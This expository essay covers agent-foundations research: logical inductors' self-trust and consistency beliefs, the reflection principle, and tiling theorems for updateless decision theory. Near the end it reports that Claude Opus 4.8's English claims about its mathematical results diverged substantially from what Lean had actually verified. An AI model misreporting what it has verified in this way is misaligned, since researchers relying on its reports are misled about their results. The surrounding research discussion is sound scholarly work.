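The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. Let φₙ be equivalent to "φₙ will cost less than 50 cents on day f(n)". PA proves that φₙ is false if it costs 50 cents or more that day, so given that it will, the inductor should price φₙ near 0, while the sharp version of the theorem would require a price of at least 50 cents. The later inductor can't tell which side of 50 cents its price is on, so telling the earlier one gives it information that the later one lacks and a good reason to disagree.

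With p = 0.49 and δₙ = 0.005, the gradual threshold gives weight 1 to every later price above 49.5 cents, so it doesn't reveal which side of 50 cents the price is on. Once the inductor has learned how these sentences work, it expects a price above 49.5 cents anyway, so it learns almost nothing from the condition. It prices φₙ at about 50 cents, which is more than 49. With p = 0.5, A never pays anything, so the price of B must also approach 0. The inductor thus learns that φₙ will almost certainly not cost noticeably more than 50 cents.

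### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

Philosophers had already debated whether a rational person must trust their future beliefs. According to Maher (1992), Goldstein in 1983 and Bas van Fraassen in 1984 proposed that rationality requires

p(A | my later probability function will be q) = q(A),

where p gives the person's current probabilities. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this principle, known as Reflection, as treating one's future self as an expert. Roughly, a person's current degree of belief in A should equal the one they expect to have, as in the theorem of no expected net update.

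Maher's counterexample is someone who is sure that they can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that they would then think they could. Reflection would require this person to be sure now that they will be able to drive safely. Other critics used the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgment. In reply, van Fraassen (1995) generalized the account and defended it without his earlier betting arguments. As Briggs explains, these counterexamples also threaten the rule that people should update by conditioning on their evidence, because that rule has a similar defense based on bets made at different times.

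The self-trust theorem depends on the later beliefs coming from a process that is itself hard to exploit, so it doesn't support trusting one's future beliefs whatever happens in the meantime. Maher's drinker shows why this condition matters. As in the trades above, someone could profit by betting at different times, buying bets on safe driving from the drinker at a low price beforehand and selling them back at a higher price at the bar. The drinker's beliefs over the whole evening are therefore exploitable, but the mistake lies in the later belief, not in the earlier distrust of it. A logical inductor can't keep making such mistakes, because the criterion applies to its later prices as well, and a trader would exploit any lapse that recurred forever. It can still make a finite number of them, since changing its prices on a few days leaves it a logical inductor.

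Spohn (2023) restates van Fraassen's principle for propositions about the world only. This excludes propositions about the person's own beliefs and also mathematics, which Spohn considers a very different topic that these methods don't suit. The inductor's theorems cover both, and they need gradual thresholds because of sentences about the inductor's own prices. The closest match to van Fraassen's equation is a more general theorem about quantities. If the inductor assumes that it will later value a bundle of goods at clearly more than 70 cents, its current expected value for the bundle is about equal to the value it expects to give the bundle later.

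### What it believes about consistency

The inductor also forms beliefs about the theory that supplies its theorems. For any computable function f, let Cₙ be the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, it proves every Cₙ, because the finitely many proofs up to that length can all be checked within PA. Even if f grows very fast, the sentences stay short, because each one gives the length as a program and an input. The list of theorems can therefore be generated efficiently, so the price of Cₙ on day n approaches $1. With f(n) = 10^(10ⁿ), C₅ covers proofs of up to 10^100,000 symbols. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a program tries a new way of finding a contradiction in PA on each input, and the inductor learns to predict by day n that the nth attempt will fail.

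The same argument works for any other consistent theory with a mechanically checkable list of axioms, so an inductor given only theorems of PA can come to trust proofs in set theory. A program could achieve these results just by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction, but the inductor also learns to recognize inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n approaches $1, even when the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found.

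The inductor never becomes certain of PA's full consistency. The limiting price of "PA is consistent" is strictly between $0 and $1, as it is for any sentence that PA leaves undecided. No theorem of PA rules out a nonstandard number that codes a proof of 0 = 1.

This agrees with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which prevents PA from proving the general statement but doesn't prevent it from proving each sentence Cₙ. It also agrees with Löb's theorem, by which PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ. The limiting price of □φ → φ is therefore $1 if PA proves φ and below $1 if it doesn't, so the inductor never becomes certain of the whole soundness schema.

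A logical inductor can, however, become confident in limited versions of the schema long before anyone could check them. PA proves every sentence of the form "if φₙ has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, then φₙ", again by checking all proofs up to that length. For an efficiently generated list φ₁, φ₂, …, the price of the nth such sentence on day n therefore approaches $1.

The self-trust theorem doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem either. If φₙ is always "0 = 1", contract A never pays, so the price of B approaches 0. So the inductor learns that it won't come to believe that 0 = 1, whereas PA can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

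Someone who believes that PA is consistent can condition the inductor on that statement. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting prices form a logical inductor for PA with the statement added as an axiom. But this inductor is uncertain whether the enlarged theory is consistent, just as the original one was uncertain about PA.

### One sentence on one day

Like the inductor's other guarantees, the theorems concern its long-run behavior on infinite sequences of sentences. They therefore don't establish whether a user should trust the inductor's current price for a particular conjecture or wait for a later one.

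We can apply the self-trust theorem to a single conjecture by letting φₙ be the same sentence every day. But if PA proves or refutes the conjecture, its price eventually settles near $1 or $0, and the error in the theorem may not become small until then. By that point, the inductor has little left to learn from its later prices. The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later prices, not those of a different inductor that sees the same theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues say the inductor's form of self-trust is subtle and deserves its own paper.

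Even where the theorem does apply, it doesn't show whether a better opinion is worth the wait, because the inductor has no goals.

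## Expected-utility agents that trust their later choices

Unlike a logical inductor, an agent that maximizes expected utility has goals, so it may have to decide whether to let a later version of itself act freely. Demski and colleagues treat such an agent as a series of moments, each making one decision. One moment trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. Trust is relative to a set of possible modifications, so an agent can trust its later self with respect to some changes but not others. The two moments can also belong to different agents, so the definition covers whether a person who could modify an AI is content with its decisions, and whether an AI that could interfere with people would let them decide for themselves, for example about shutting it down.

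Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling. Demski thinks it is better to prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties and will keep them than to prove that every action is safe. Demski also thinks that expected utility describes agents better. Armstrong showed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski thinks results based on probability can be strong enough without suspicious-looking devices to get around the theorem. Demski still expects Löb-like reasoning to matter for cooperation, but would prefer to use Payor's lemma there.

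### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Many agents that maximize expected utility would want to change themselves. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, the expected gain is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 for an agent that would pay and $0 for one that would refuse. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing. An agent that follows either theory would therefore want to rewrite itself before the flip so that it would pay.

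In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. It calculates expected utility from its prior, the probabilities it started with, without updating them on what it has seen. It therefore pays the $10, and it seems not to need to bind its later self.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, deals with one observation at a time. On observing o, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

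E(u | I do a on observing o),

where u is utility and E is the expected value under the prior. This can go wrong when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent is 90% sure that its other choice is red, whatever it does now, then pressing red is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 and pressing green is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1. It therefore presses red both times. It would press green only if it gave its other choice more than a one-in-three chance of being green.

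Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. Pressing green both times is the best policy, so the agent chooses it whatever it would otherwise have expected itself to do.

### Why UDT 1.1 tiles so easily

A tiling theorem has to assume that the environment is fair, because an environment could punish agents that don't modify themselves. For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behavior. Suppose one policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron today so that it turns left tomorrow. Under another policy, the robot pretends to use the soldering iron so well that no observer could tell, and turns left tomorrow anyway. By the fairness assumption, the two policies are equally good. UDT 1.1 can choose the second one directly, so it never strictly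 prefers to modify itself.

The proof is correct, but it involves almost no trust. A single calculation fixes every action at the start, leaving no later decisions for the agent to trust. No powerful agent could work out its response to every situation in advance, and the Vingean principle requires an agent to trust successors whose particular actions it can't predict.

UDT 1.0 leaves each decision until the agent faces it, but it doesn't tile in every situation. In the button problem, an agent that expects to press red would gain by pressing green and rewiring itself to press green the second time. Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions looks at least as good when considered separately. Tiling then follows in a few lines. They find this assumption unsatisfying too, because it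 comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

### An agent that reasons about its own rule

In their third theorem, the agent has more to reason about. Suppose a robot using UDT 1.0 can charge its battery or wait in the morning, and take the left or right road in the evening. The expected utilities are as follows.

| | Left road | Right road |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 10 | 6 |
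| Wait | 7 | 3 |

While charging or waiting, the robot can also rewire itself to take a particular road in the evening. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a self-modification is worth the same as pretending to make it and then choosing the action it would have forced. Charging while rewiring itself to go left is therefore worth 10, the same as charging and then going left.
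- Faith in joint argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value): suppose the agent knows only that its evening action will be the one that belongs to the best pair, whichever that is. With the best morning action, it must still expect at least the value of the best pair, which is 10.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the evening action that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair. In the example, this is the left road, which is worth at least 7 whatever the robot does in the morning, while the right road is worth at most 6.
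- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the evening, though it need not know which action this will produce.

Now suppose the robot considers waiting and rewiring itself to go right.

1. By fine-grained fairness, this is worth the same as waiting and then going right, which is 3.
2. If the robot is going to go right, the best ordinary morning action is to charge, which is worth 6.
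3. The best pair of actions is worth at least as much as this. Its value is 10.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the robot expects at least 10 from charging, given that it will take the evening action from the best pair.
5. By action coordination, that evening action is also the one that looks best on its own. So the robot expects at least 10 from charging, given that it will take the evening action that looks best on its own.
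6. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the robot is already certain that it will take this action, so the condition makes no difference. It expects at least 10 from charging.

The same steps work for any self-modification. The best one, charging while rewiring itself to go left, is worth exactly 10, so the robot has no reason to prefer it to just charging. The last three steps don't refer to the left road. The robot can trust its evening choice because of the rule that produces it, without knowing what the choice will be.

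### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

The argument relies mainly on the assumption of faith in joint argmax. Suppose the robot knows the four values in the table but isn't sure that it will compare them correctly in the evening, and gives itself a 50% chance of taking each road. It then expects only (10 + 6)/2 = 8 from charging, so it prefers to rewire itself to go left. To avoid this, it has to expect the full 10 from a choice it can't yet identify. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent must estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice.

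The agent can also satisfy the assumption by overestimating the value of its later choice. If the robot expected 12 from its evening choice, the proof would still work. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent doesn't modify itself, but doesn't show that this is the right decision.

An alternative proof in the paper's appendix requires the agent to trust a single best choice instead of a best pair, but the agent must also be certain that learning one of its actions would never change which other action is best. Both proofs also use expected values of statements about the agent's own expected values. Christiano's self-describing probabilities could make these well defined, but no program can compute those probabilities.

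The limits on self-modification are also severe, since real changes to a program usually affect more than one response and may not work as intended. In *Communication & Trust* (2025), Demski gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, instead of treating self-modifications as a separate class whose effects are certain. Demski's *understanding trust project update* (2026) describes this as an incremental improvement. Demski and colleagues expect some limits to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time.

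### When forcing an action differs from choosing it

Fine-grained fairness can fail when an agent's choices are evidence about what others will do. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example. Alice and Bob each deploy a successor to play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each successor can be either an updateless agent or a defect-bot, which never pays. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless agent, and that two updateless agents would almost certainly make the same choice. But she believes that her own choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do.

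An updateless successor would pay. It expects −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 from paying and about nothing from refusing, since its counterpart would then refuse too. Alice can predict that Bob's successor will pay if it is updateless, but she thinks her own choice of successor doesn't affect whether it pays. She therefore expects $4 from an updateless agent and $5 from a defect-bot, and deploys the defect-bot. If the players could see each other's successors, the updateless agent would be a much better choice.

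Alice follows evidential decision theory, but Finnveden thinks the argument probably extends to updateless parents. The parent's choice of a successor may correlate with different things than the successor's own choice does. Forcing a successor to defect is worth $5 to Alice, but an updateless successor that chose to defect would expect about $0. Fine-grained fairness requires these two values to be equal.

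Demski replied that tiling theorems have to assume that the environment responds only to what an agent does, not to how it decides, and that binding oneself beforehand is just another way of deciding. Finnveden agreed that this assumption would probably answer the example but doubted that it holds in practice. When a person programs an AI to take some action, that decision probably correlates mostly with other people's decisions, whereas the AI's decision to take the same action a thousand years later, as a superintelligence, probably correlates mostly with other superintelligences' decisions. This objection is serious because a theory of trust is most useful when the successor is very different from its parent. Demski holds that if the assumption fails, UDT should at least choose a sensible successor, even if the successor doesn't use UDT.

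### Attempts with logical inductors

A realistic agent also needs probabilities for calculations it has not finished, which a logical inductor can provide. The forum user Diffractor explored this approach in two posts, dated June and August 2018 in LessWrong's index *Tiling Agents*. The June post explains a result by Sam Eisenstat about an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose its actions. Under certain conditions, the agent eventually doesn't prefer to let any other efficient program choose its actions for a fixed number of steps. However, the proof requires that the agent can calculate the other program's actions in advance, which avoids most of what makes trust difficult.

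The number of steps is also hard to increase, because the proof extends trust one step at a time and each step adds a small error. Diffractor compares the agent to someone who knows steady swimming would bring them to a distant island but stays on land because they aren't sure they would keep swimming the whole way.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, the August post, covers only one step of lookahead. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the program that will act next. The proof that it will choose another expected-utility maximizer relies on four assumptions. One is that the expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the action the agent actually takes. An agent that uses causal decision theory can violate this. It always loses at matching pennies against a perfect predictor, so it expects 0 from playing. But it also thinks the choice it didn't make would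 have won, and comes to value heads and tails at 0.5 each.

The post also assumes that the environment is fair and that the agent can copy a rival program's next action. Suppose the environment rewards a certain dance, and the agent isn't sure of the steps but knows of a program that performs them correctly. The agent would have a reason to become that program, unless it could work out the program's next move and make that move itself.

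The remaining assumption is that the agent trusts its later expected values even when it reasons from a supposition about what it will do. One commenter found this unreasonable because there are some true sentences that a logical inductor never becomes certain of. Diffractor replied that the agent needs this trust only for suppositions it can check by the next step, but later became less confident of the assumption.

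The proof also assumes that the next agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. An agent that explores at random, to learn about actions it would otherwise rarely take, doesn't always do this. The proof's equalities are exact, but logical inductors satisfy them only in the limit.

### An agent whose prior is a poor guide

UDT makes this harder because the agent always acts on its prior. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an agent that used them as its prior could stay committed to very bad decisions. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated wherever this does no harm.

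They show what this would mean with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees several practice flips first. Suppose that after tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice flips. UDT 1.1 uses the flips to estimate the chance of heads, and pays if this is below 10/11. At 10/11, the expected loss of 10/11 × $10 equals the expected gain of 1/11 × $100. Suppose instead that Omega gives out the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice flips it might have seen. UDT 1.1 ignores the flips and pays, because the coin is fair on average.

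So UDT 1.1 uses evidence unless it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its calculations the same way, but it isn't clear what counts as an observation when the agent has only thought for longer.

Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction treats the inductor's entire list of prices as the observation. A sentence that states all of tomorrow's prices is far too long for today's market to trade. The inductor's guarantees don't depend on how it prices such long sentences, so Eisenstat could choose their probabilities freely. Two of the rules are:

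- Given that tomorrow's price list will be Q, today's probability of φ is the price of φ in Q.
- Today's price of φ is the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by today's probability of each list.

The second rule is an exact version of the no-expected-net-update theorem. When tomorrow's list arrives, moving to the new prices is an ordinary Bayesian update, which provides the kind of observation UDT requires.

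These rules also permit an absurd solution, in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's price list will be the same as today's and so gives probability 0 to any change in prices. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that UDT 1.0 would tile under further conditions. One is that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. Another, proposed by Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general statement also believes its instances.

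### Replacing omniscience with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a draft from 2026, weakens the assumption that the agent knows how good its future choice will be. The agent may underestimate this value by up to ε. Only step 4 of the proof uses the assumption, and steps 5 and 6 don't change the value, so no self-modification can be worth over ε more than the best ordinary action. When the robot expected 8 from charging instead of 10, ε was 2, which is what it thought it would gain by rewiring itself.

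The draft then lets the agent face the same decisions repeatedly and learn the value of each pair of actions from its rewards. It uses a theory of bounded rationality by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in which hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards, and the agent tests these promises. The average error approaches 0 over time, and therefore so does the agent's average preference for modifying itself, though it may still prefer to do so on particular occasions.

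Action coordination is harder to guarantee. The draft's first solution assumes that the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choice in the other. Without this assumption, an agent can reject an action that is better in every case. Suppose action A yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's choice in the other situation, and action B yields 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 either way. But if the agent expects to choose badly in the other situation when it takes A and well when it takes B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it takes B.

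The agent doesn't need this independence if it meets a weaker condition that it can check from its own estimates, but it may then settle for a policy that isn't the best. Alternatively, it can commit to trying every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. If each pair has a constant average reward, the agent learns which is best. It doesn't need to try irreversible self-modifications, because by fine-grained fairness each is worth the same as some pair of ordinary actions.

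Learning the values improves on assuming that the agent already knows them, but it gives up some of what made UDT 1.0 interesting. The learning agent estimates the value of every pair and picks the best one, much as UDT 1.1 does. Trying every pair can't help an agent that acts only once, or one that has to trust a successor to do something new. The successor must also keep using the same inductor, and the draft leaves open what happens if a successor has its own.

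### When one inductor should trust another

Demski has since turned to that kind of case. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a project description for applicants to an AI safety research program, he has put less emphasis on perfecting decision theory so that he can model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies. In the new model, the agents update their beliefs in the usual way. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and another represents AI progress. Demski asks when the first should trust the second, a question the self-trust theorem leaves open.

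Demski describes early work on this with Anson Berns in *What comes with cheap math?* (2026). They started from *Deference Done Better*, a philosophy paper that defines deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision using the expert's opinions instead of one's own. They carried its results over to logical inductors, then investigated which designs would deserve this kind of trust. Demski worked mainly on positive results and Berns on negative ones.

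They did most of the mathematics with Claude Opus 4.8, which Demski asked to verify everything in Lean. At the time of the post, Demski hadn't read the Lean proofs or the formal statements of the theorems. Questioning the AI had several times uncovered large gaps between its English claims and what Lean had verified. Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended and whether the assumptions fit the real world.

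Demski also lists problems with the model. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large sum in one of two boxes only if it expected the agent to take only that box. They therefore usually find that box empty. The model also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, which can make an AI's predictions accurate without making them a good basis for decisions. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money.
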